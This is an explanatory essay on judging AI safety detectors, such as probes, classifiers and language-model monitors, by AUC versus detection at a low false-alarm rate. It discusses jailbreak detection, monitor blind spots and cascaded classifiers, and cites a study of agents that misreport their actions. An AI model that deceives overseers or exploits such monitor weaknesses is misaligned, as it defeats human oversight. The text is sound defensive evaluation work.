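# Comparing AI safety detectors when overall AUC and performance at the working threshold disagree

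## What do an AUC and an operating point each measure?

Developers and operators of AI systems use detectors to look for misuse, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), deception and other unsafe behaviour in far more text than people could read. A detector is any system that gives an input, output or action a suspicion score. It may be a separate classifier, a language model instructed to act as a monitor, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations as its input. Researchers often rank detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which summarises performance across every possible cut-off between "flag" and "ignore". An operator has to pick one cut-off, usually one with few false alarms. AUC and performance at that cut-off are calculated from the same scores, but the detector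 with the higher AUC sometimes catches less unsafe behaviour at the chosen cut-off.

### From a score to an alarm

One example is the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which detects "high-stakes" conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks for medical advice. The probe takes activations from one of the model's 80 layers, computes a weighted average over the whole conversation and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.

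A conversation that the probe should flag is a positive, and one that it should let pass is a negative. The score alone decides nothing. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector then flags every example that scores above it. That leaves four possible outcomes. A positive above the threshold is a true positive, and a positive below it is a false negative, or a miss. A negative above the threshold is a false positive, or false alarm, and a negative below it is a true negative. Two rates summarise the four counts:

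TPR (true positive rate) = positives flagged ÷ all positives

FPR (false positive rate) = negatives flagged ÷ all negatives

The TPR is also called recall or detection rate. Its denominator is the number of positives, while the FPR's is the number of negatives, so neither rate depends on how many examples the other class has.

In practice the threshold usually comes from the negatives alone. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule out for jailbreak detectors. The operator fixes a false-positive budget α, the highest FPR that he or she will accept, collects a set C of harmless prompts, and computes

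τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

where s(x) is the detector's score for prompt x and Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of the scores above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, ten of the prompts score above τ. Attacks play no part in this step. They come in afterwards, when the evaluator counts how many of them clear the threshold. The pair of FPR and TPR at the threshold in use is the detector's operating point, and "TPR at 1% FPR" is shorthand for the TPR when the threshold lets 1% of negatives through as false alarms.

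At a 1% false positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detects 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor they ran for comparison detects 55%. At that rate, the probe would catch 430 of 1,000 high-stakes conversations, miss the other 570, and wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 low-stakes ones.

An operating point also depends on whether the evaluator counts single turns or whole runs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on AI agents that carry out office and shopping tasks over many turns and sometimes misreport what they did. Its probe for outright false claims catches 18.9% of deceptive runs at 1% FPR, but that FPR is measured on single neutral turns. Runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, an honest run of that length would have about a 15% chance of setting off at least one. False alarms are surely not exactly independent,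 but a reader who took the 1% as a rate per run could be far off.

### The curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so neither the TPR nor the FPR can fall. The ROC curve plots TPR (vertical) against FPR (horizontal) as the threshold moves from above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing, to below the lowest, where it flags everything. Every possible operating point for the detector lies on this curve.

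The AUC, which many papers write AUROC, is the area under the curve. Because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the curve's average height, which is the average TPR over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. A detector that scores at random has a curve along the diagonal and an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues average more than 0.91 over their test datasets. An AUC can also fall below 0.5. Tehabsim and colleagues ran HiddenDetect, a detector that works from a language model's hidden states, on Llama-3-8B and measured an AUC of 0.090 for one family of jailbreaks, which means it nearly always scored the attacks as less suspicious than the harmless prompts.

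The same number has a second reading that does not mention a curve at all. Draw one positive and one negative at random. The AUC is the chance that the positive has the higher score. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who were then comparing imaging systems by the area without much sense of what it stood for. To compute it, compare each of the m positives with each of the n negatives, score the comparison 1 if the positive is higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative is higher, and divide the total by m × n. The total is the Mann-Whitney statistic U (statisticians also know the procedure as the Wilcoxon test), so

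AUC = U ÷ (m × n)

To see why the area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs, one can draw the curve by going through the examples from the highest score to the lowest. With m positives and n negatives, each positive moves the curve up by 1/m and each negative moves it right by 1/n. Each move right adds a column to the area, and the column's height is the share of positives that outscore that negative. The columns therefore add up to the share of pairs ranked correctly, however the scores are distributed.

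### Ten scores by hand

Suppose an evaluation set has four positives and six negatives, so 24 pairs, and two detectors score it as follows.

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Detector 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

For Detector 1, the positives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 each score higher than five negatives (all except the one at 0.95), and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than four. That makes 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19 correctly ranked pairs out of 24, an AUC of 0.79. For Detector 2, the positives at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all six negatives, the one at 0.35 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.15 scores higher than two. That makes 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 correctly ranked pairs, a lower AUC of 0.75.

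Now let the operator allow no false alarm on this set. Detector 1 needs a threshold of at least 0.95 to keep its highest negative quiet, and no positive scores that high, so it catches nothing. Detector 2 needs only 0.7, and catches two positives of four. Going through the other budgets gives the whole of both curves:

| False alarms allowed | FPR | TPR, Detector 1 | TPR, Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
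| 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 of 6 | 33% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average of the first six rows in each TPR column equals the AUC, 0.79 and 0.75, because these rows are the heights of the six columns under the curve. Detector 1's lead comes from the rows for one, two and three false alarms. A single harmless example with a very high score makes Detector 1 misrank only four of the 24 pairs, but it also reduces the detector's TPR to zero when no false alarms are allowed. Ten examples are far too few to justify preferring either detector, but the arithmetic is the same with ten thousand.

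### Ties

Many real detectors, unlike the two in the example, give some positives and negatives the same score, particularly language models that answer on a short scale or with only yes or no. Hanley and McNeil worked through a case with ties, in which a radiologist rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal CT images from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Each tie counts as half a point, so the total is 2,487 + 155 = 2,642 and the AUC is 0.893. On the graph, a group of tied examples forms one sloping line instead of separate steps up and across, and the half-points account for the area under that line. Hanley and McNeil also fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings, which had a slightly larger area of 0.911. Coarse scales tend to lower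 the AUC slightly.

When scores tie, the AUC can also hide how few thresholds a detector offers. Suppose Detector 2 reported only "yes" for scores above 0.75 and "no" for the rest. Two positives would then rank above all six negatives, and the other two would tie with all six. Counting each tie as half, the AUC would be (12 + 6)/24 = 0.75, the same as before. But only the operating points in the top and bottom rows of the table would remain. An operator willing to accept two false alarms to catch a third positive would have no threshold for doing so, and could only try for it by flagging some of the "no" answers at random.

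### What the AUC ignores

AUC does not depend on the threshold, because counting the pairs doesn't involve one. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 only shifts the operating point along the curve. AUC also doesn't depend on the scores' actual values, only on their order. Squaring all the scores in the example would keep every pair in the same order, so both AUCs would stay the same. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that 0.5 is a sensible threshold. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's scores were not well enough calibrated to treat 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, so they used the median score instead.

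The AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of positives in the traffic that the detector receives. If we replace each of the six negatives with ten copies, Detector 1 ranks 190 of 240 pairs correctly, which is still 0.79. The TPR and FPR at any given threshold also stay the same, but the mix of alarms changes. At a threshold of 0.55, Detector 1 flagged three positives and one negative before the copying, and it flags three positives and ten negatives afterward. Researchers can therefore build evaluation sets with as many positives as negatives, as McKenzie and colleagues did, without distorting the AUC.

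The invariance covers only the proportions of positives and negatives, though. The AUC can change if the negatives are harder or the attacks are of a different kind. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on one model, Llama-2, against twelve families of jailbreak, and its AUC ranged from 0.895 for one family to 0.981 for another. An AUC therefore describes how a detector performs on a particular set of positives and negatives. The figure of 0.91 for the high-stakes probes comes from conversations labelled by GPT-4o, after the researchers removed those it rated as ambiguous. Borderline conversations are presumably harder to rank, so I would be surprised if the figure held up in full on unfiltered traffic.

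### Why AUC became the usual summary

Radar engineers devised the ROC curve during the Second World War, and psychologists and then radiologists adopted it. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil described the area under the curve (AUC) as the most common index for summarizing it. *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) examined AUC as a performance measure for machine learning algorithms, and AUC has since become a standard way to compare classifiers in that field.

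AUC is appealing partly because a single number makes it possible to rank detectors. A paper that tests a dozen detectors on six datasets can put all the results in one chart, which would be hard to do with 72 curves. But quite different curves can have the same AUC. Hanley and McNeil pointed out that two curves may enclose the same area and still cross.

AUC also uses every example. The smallest test set of McKenzie and colleagues has 86 medical dialogues, half of them high-stakes, so AUC compares 43 × 43 = 1,849 pairs. These pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same 86 dialogues. One per cent of 43 negatives is less than half a dialogue, so the TPR at 1% FPR on that set depends on the score of the single highest-scoring negative.

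The main advantage of AUC is that it needs no threshold. People who publish a detector seldom know what traffic it will see or how many false alarms its users will tolerate, and different detectors often score on unrelated scales. For example, McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with prompted language models, which were scored by how likely the model found two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. A threshold of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for a probe and a prompted model, but AUC depends only on how each detector ranks the conversations, so it can be compared without adjustment. Hanley and McNeil wanted, on principle, to separate an imaging system's ability to discriminate from the decisions surrounding its use, including considerations such as the real mix of sick and healthy patients and the relative seriousness of the two kinds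 of error. That separation suits a scanner that many hospitals will use in different ways, but it is less suitable for a safety monitor with a single operator who knows roughly how much traffic there is and how many alarms the reviewers can handle.

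## Which false positive rates matter for AI safety detectors?

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The operator can run the same detector at either of two thresholds:

| | 1% FPR, 80% TPR | 0.1% FPR, 50% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 4.8% |

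Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. An FPR of 1% sounds strict, but it applies to 999,900 harmless requests, while the TPR applies to only 100 harmful ones. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = b × TPR ÷ (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

For half of the alarms to be correct at an 80% TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.008%, or 80 false alarms in a million requests.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a site whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it raises two real alarms and one false one on a typical day, a precision of 66%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to 2%. The TPR matters much less. With the FPR at 1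 in 100,000, lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. Cutting the weaker detector's FPR to 1 in 1,000,000 would raise its precision to 93%.

Low base rates also make a detector look more reliable than it is when it lets a request through. Suppose 100 in a million requests are harmful. At 1% FPR and 80% TPR, a detector lets through roughly 990,000 requests, and all but 20 of them are harmless. But a detector that never flagged anything would let through all million requests, and 99.99% of them would be harmless.

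### How many alarms can reviewers and users bear?

Suppose the operator's staff can read 500 alarms a day. At 1% FPR they can read about one alarm in twenty, and if they choose at random they will find 4 of the 80 harmful requests that the detector flagged. At 0.1% FPR they can read nearly half of the alarms and will find about 24 of 50, so they find fewer harmful requests at the threshold with the higher TPR. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first is the same as raising the threshold until only 500 alarms are left, which here means an FPR of about 0.05%. In general, when positives are rare, the highest FPR that reviewers can handle is roughly the number of alarms they can read divided by the number of requests. For this operator the useful part of the ROC curve ends at 0.05%, and AUC gives that part one two-thousandth of the total weight.

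False alarms take time to read, and they can also make people stop trusting the detector. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the point where half its alerts were false. A team whose whole job is to read alarms may be more patient than Axelsson's lone security officer, who has other duties, but both thresholds in the table give precision far below 50%.

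If a detector blocks requests by itself, nobody has to review its alarms, but every false positive blocks a legitimate request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The prototype used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, to block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, participants in Anthropic's bounty program found no jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

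Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives for the improved version, then chose the thresholds within those limits that gave the highest TPR on their jailbreak set. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals for multi-turn queries and an FPR of up to 5% for single-turn ones. They allowed 5 percentage points of additional refusals on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look dangerous. The acceptable FPR therefore depended on which harmless requests were used to measure it, even within one system.

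### False alarms per what?

False alarms accumulate over an agent's actions as they do over the turns of a run in *AgentDecept*. If a monitor scores ten actions per task with an FPR of 5% each, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during a harmless task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. Real false alarms tend to cluster, because a task that looks suspicious at one step often looks suspicious at the next. If they always came together, the rate per task would be 5%, and if no two ever fell in the same task it would be 50%, so the per-action figure alone leaves a tenfold range. To hold the rate per task at 1%, still assuming independence, the operator would need about 0.1% per action. Harmful tasks also give the monitor several chances, which raises the TPR per task, so a fair comparison needs both rates in the same unit.

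The number of chances for a false positive can be far higher than ten. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops it as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so a single false positive is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested how very long prompts affect probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the traffic of Google's Gemini models. One probe keeps a moving average of its scores from token to token and uses the highest value. It wrongly flagged 1.01% of short, ordinary coding requests, but 13.55% of similar requests with whole code repositories added, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages over the entire prompt wrongly flagged 1.05% of the short requests and 0.5% of the long ones.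 But it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, presumably because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over so much text.

### Blocking alone or passing cases on

A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a second check. In two-stage detection, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a stronger detector, which uses more compute and makes the decision. The first stage can then have an FPR that users would never tolerate from a detector that blocked requests directly. But it needs a high TPR, because anything it misses never reaches the second stage.

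For example, suppose the first stage in the million-request service has a 5% FPR and a 95% TPR. It passes on about 50,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. If the second stage flags 80% of those harmful requests and 0.2% of the harmless ones, it raises 76 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The two stages together have a TPR of 76%, an FPR of 0.01% and a precision of 43%. The 0.2% is the weak point in this calculation. The second stage's FPR on ordinary traffic would be too optimistic here, because the harmless requests that the first stage wrongly flags are harder to classify than average.

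Anthropic researchers have studied how much computation such a design saves. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried several cheap first stages in front of a large classifier that looked for prompts about biological weapons. They calculated the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. That share is simply its FPR. They assumed for illustration that a probe adds 0.1% to the computation of the model it guards. If the second stage costs as much as the guarded model itself, an f of 5% gives a total of 5.1%, about a twentieth of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. A tenfold saving only requires an FPR just under 10%. In their tests, both a probe and a version of the guarded model with one retrained layer cut the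 cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing the performance of the whole system. They judged performance by the area under the curve between 0.1% and 10% FPR, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale, because they did not consider ordinary AUC reliable at low FPRs.

In some configurations, the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two detectors made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more would-be false positives than true positives. An attacker could reverse that advantage by finding harmful prompts that the weaker detector scores as harmless. They did not test attacks aimed at their own classifiers, and the attacks in their evaluation came from people trying to defeat a different system.

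Anthropic later built a two-stage system for its products. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They chose the first-stage threshold by TPR, so that the detector flagged the vast majority of known attacks, and the second-stage threshold by FPR, so that the classifier, used by itself, flagged 0.1% of WildChat. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version, whose first stage is a probe, about 5.5% did, and the system refused 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

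Kramár and colleagues used their probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and sent only the cases in between to a prompted Gemini model. The upper threshold therefore needs a low FPR, because nothing checks the probe's classifications above it. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

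### Rates that developers have published

Most published rates for systems in or near deployment come from the developers' own papers, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Detector | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, improved version, chemical weapons | Additional refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points |
| Sharma and colleagues, improved version, wider set of weapons | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
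| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, final version | Refused queries in a month of traffic | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | False positives on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | False positives on harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.71% |

The 0.38-point figure corresponds to 19 out of 5,000 conversations. At that setting, the guarded model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The 1.74% rate comes from the same method with different rules about what to block, so quoting 0.38 as the false positive rate of Constitutional Classifiers in general would be misleading.

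Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, a reduction of almost 90%. Most of that reduction may not come from the new design, because their own implementation of the older design had a rate of 0.073%, and the reduction from that is only about a third. Two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses in them more often. The final system combines a low refusal rate with better resistance to attack and uses much less computing power.

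The 0.05% figure is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system would have refused. It comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it, and some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse. When positives are very rare, the flag rate is a close upper bound on the FPR. In the example with 100 harmful requests in a million, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80% give a flag rate of 1.008%. The chance that a user is wrongly refused at least once can be much higher than the rate per query. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, has a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

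Kramár and colleagues knew which test prompts were harmless, so the rates they report are actual false positive rates. But they measured these rates on test sets. Google has used the findings to deploy probes, and the paper doesn't report those probes' false positive rates in deployment. An FPR of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, which helps explain the interest in a second stage. The 6.71% rate applies to questions such as how a well-known data breach happened. If these made up 1% of traffic, they would raise the overall FPR only from 0.70% to 0.76%, but a security professional who asked them all day would set off a false alarm about once every fifteen requests.

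The researchers accepted this imbalance deliberately. When choosing a threshold, they weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false positive on a harmless cybersecurity question. Different weights could favour a different detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, had an FPR of 0.3% on ordinary prompts, lower than the selected probe's, but its FPR of 14.09% on the cybersecurity questions was more than double the probe's.

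### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In its launch statement, Anthropic reported from early data that the safeguards had triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It also warned that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

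Users noticed the false positives at once. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

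The 5% is a trigger rate, which can't be converted to a false positive rate without more information. It includes sessions in which the classifiers correctly flagged an attempt at misuse. It is also measured per session, and a session may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 5% is also an average over all users, and the rate probably differs greatly between a biology student and someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

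The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a positive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocking "What is protein?" was a true positive if positives include every question about biology, but a false positive if they include only requests that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic uses the second definition when it describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so many of the false positives resulted from policy, and a more accurate classifier would not have eliminated them.

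When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a classifier that, by its own account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 7 August it announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which in its own tests cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still be sent there. On 1 September 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

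An 85% reduction in fallbacks could come from better separation of harmful and harmless biology, a decision to let more borderline requests through, or both. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give the TPR of either the old or the new version, so outsiders cannot tell how much detection, if any, the company gave up to reduce false alarms.

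## How can a detector with a higher AUC catch less at the threshold in use?

The AUC is the average TPR over all false positive rates, so the rates from 0 to 1% can add at most 0.01 to it. A detector that catches no positives up to 1% FPR and all of them above that has an AUC of 0.99, but it would catch nothing for an operator who must keep the FPR at or below 1%.

### What an AUC guarantees

Call the budget b and the TPR at that budget TPR(b). The ROC curve never falls, so its height is at most TPR(b) to the left of b and at most 1 to the right. Adding the two areas gives

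AUC ≤ b × TPR(b) + (1 − b)

and therefore

TPR(b) ≥ (AUC − 1 + b) ÷ b

This guarantee is empty unless the AUC exceeds 1 − b.

| AUC | Guaranteed TPR at 5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | none | none |
| 0.98 | 60% | none | none |
| 0.995 | 90% | 50% | none |
| 0.9995 | 99% | 95% | 50% |

An average AUC of about 0.91, like that of McKenzie and colleagues' probes, guarantees something only at budgets above 9%.

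Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the range of AUCs compatible with a single operating point. If the TPR is t at an FPR of b, the AUC can lie anywhere between t(1 − b) and 1 − b + tb. McKenzie and colleagues' TPR of 43% at 1% FPR is therefore compatible with any AUC from 0.43 to 0.994. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that every nondecreasing curve from the bottom left corner to the top right is the ROC curve of some pair of score distributions, so the extremes are mathematically possible.

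A detector with a fairly low AUC can still be useful. Suppose 60% of positives score above every negative, and the other 40% score above a randomly chosen negative only half the time. The AUC is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. With the threshold set just above the highest-scoring negative, this detector catches 60% of positives with no false alarms.

### If a higher score always means more suspicion

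The detector with an AUC of 0.99 is a strange one, because its top scores all belong to harmless examples. One might hope that real detectors behave better, so that an example is never less likely to be positive for having a higher score. Gneiting and Vogel show that this condition holds exactly when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets no steeper from left to right. Concavity narrows the possible range of TPRs. For an AUC between 0.5 and 1 − b,

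b ÷ (2 × (1 − AUC)) ≤ TPR(b) ≤ 2 × AUC − 1 + b

The lower limit comes from a curve that rises in a straight line to a TPR of 100% and then stays flat. The upper limit comes from a curve that rises straight to the operating point and then runs straight to the top right corner. The range is still wide. With an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at 1% FPR can be anywhere from 10% to 91%.

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes two ranking methods that come very close to these limits. Each method ranks 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 of the positives at the top, the second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom, and both order the remaining cases at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. In a much larger set with the same proportions, the first would catch about 41% of the positives at 1% FPR, and the second would catch 1.7%.

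Ranking plainly harmless examples lower can raise AUC as much as ranking harmful ones higher. But the first change barely helps a safety detector with a strict limit on alarms, since a recipe request that drops from the middle of the ranking to the bottom would not have set off an alarm anyway.

### Two detectors with normally distributed scores

The usual way to study the shape of a ROC curve is the binormal model, which assumes that the scores of negatives and positives each follow a normal distribution. Let the negatives have mean μₙ and standard deviation σₙ, let the positives have mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, and define

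a = (μₚ − μₙ) ÷ σₚ

c = σₙ ÷ σₚ

So a is the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations of the positives, and c is the spread of the negatives relative to that of the positives. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z for the standard normal quantile of the FPR, which is −2.33 for an FPR of 1%. The threshold that gives this FPR is μₙ − σₙz, and the share of positives above it is

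TPR = Φ(a + cz)

The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's is also normal, with mean μₚ − μₙ and variance σₚ² + σₙ². The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(a ÷ √(1 + c²))

Take detector A, with a = 3 and c = 1.5, and detector B, with a = 1.6 and c = 0.6.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 5% | 40% |
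| TPR at 1% FPR | 31% | 58% |
| TPR at 6% FPR | 75% | 75% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 86% | 80% |
| TPR at 20% FPR | 96% | 86% |

The curves cross where 3 + 1.5z equals 1.6 + 0.6z, at z = −1.56, which is an FPR of about 6%. B catches more below that rate, but A has the higher AUC because it catches more over the other 94% of the FPR axis.

On a scale where each detector's negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, A's positives have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Nearly all of them score well above a typical negative, but few score very high, and the threshold for 1% FPR is 2.33, just above their mean. B's positives have a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1.67. Many of them score well above 2.33, but about 5% score below the average negative, compared with roughly 0.1% for A. These very low scores reduce B's AUC, but at 1% FPR a positive at the bottom of the ranking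 counts the same as one just below the threshold, because both are misses.

If the two score distributions had equal spreads (c = 1), the AUC would determine the whole curve. A detector with A's AUC would then catch 51% of positives at 1% FPR, and one with B's would catch 35%. Anyone who uses AUC to judge low-FPR performance implicitly assumes something like this, and here that assumption gives the wrong order. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a similar reversal between two real detectors on Llama-3.

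### Why not to extrapolate the binormal curve

A and B are illustrations, and real scores need not be normal. Gneiting and Vogel fitted binormal curves to four datasets, three from medicine and one from weather forecasting, and tested the fit. The model failed at the 5% significance level on the two larger datasets, which had 3,450 and 5,449 examples. It passed on the other two, but they had only 116 and 113 examples, which may be too few to reveal a poor fit.

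A model can also fit most of the curve well and still be unreliable at low FPRs. For the weather data, Gneiting and Vogel fitted a binormal curve and one based on beta distributions, and both lay close to the observed curve. Their fitted parameters imply TPRs of 4.4% and 5.8%, respectively, at 1% FPR. At 0.1% FPR, the TPRs are 0.4% and 0.9%, a more than twofold difference.

The binormal model also has a flaw in the tails. Its ROC curve is concave only when the positives and negatives have equal spreads. A's negatives have a wider spread than its positives, so the model implies that above a certain score, higher scores are weaker evidence of a positive. For A, that score corresponds to an FPR of about 0.016%, which is too low to check with most test sets.

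Evaluators are most tempted to extrapolate when they have only a few hundred negatives and want the TPR at 0.1% FPR. If they fit a normal distribution to those negatives, their estimate depends on the assumption that the rarest harmless examples are more extreme versions of ordinary ones. In chatbot traffic, the rarest ones may be different in kind, such as a moderator's request to summarize a pasted list of abusive messages.

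### A few harmless examples with extreme scores

In the ten-score example, one harmless outlier reduced Detector 1's TPR to zero. The same can happen on a large scale. If 1% of the harmless traffic reaching detector B outscores every positive, B's AUC falls only from 0.915 to 0.906, but its TPR at 1% FPR falls from 58% to zero. At 2% FPR, it would catch 58% again.

Some of these "harmless" examples may not be harmless. Evaluators often take negatives from real conversations that nobody has checked one by one, and Tehabsim and colleagues list the automatically derived labels of WildChat's harmless prompts among their study's limitations. If one negative in 200 is actually an attack, a detector that correctly gives all of these attacks high scores uses up half of the false positives allowed at a 1% FPR. A worse detector that misses them uses up none. It is worth reading the highest-scoring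 negatives before concluding that a detector scores too many harmless examples highly, and at 1% FPR there are usually few enough to read.

### Easy and hard kinds of positive

The AUC and the TPR are both averages over the positives, so each equals the average of its values for the different kinds of attack, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set. Even with the same weights, one detector can have the higher AUC and another the higher TPR.

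Suppose a specialist detector scores one kind of jailbreak above every negative and scores all other kinds at random. A generalist detector has an AUC of 0.90 on every kind, with normally distributed scores that have the same spread for positives and negatives, so its TPR is 30% at 1% FPR. The specialist has the higher AUC only if its own kind makes up more than 80% of the positives, but it has the higher TPR at 1% FPR once that share exceeds 30%. Between those two shares, the generalist has the higher AUC and the specialist catches more at the threshold. The comparison therefore depends on the mix of attacks, which the evaluator may have chosen for convenience.

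Perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, are close to specialists of this sort. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, one such filter had an average AUC of only 0.595 across twelve jailbreak families. But with a 1% budget, it caught every prompt from SAA, a family whose prompts end in a machine-optimised suffix.

### Bunched and tied scores

Positives with nearly the same score tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with MTK, which compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for SAA. It caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The FPRs come from 500 harmless prompts, so they correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. If the scores of harmless and SAA prompts were normally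 distributed with equal spreads, a detector with the same AUC would catch about 73% of the SAA prompts at the 5.4% FPR.

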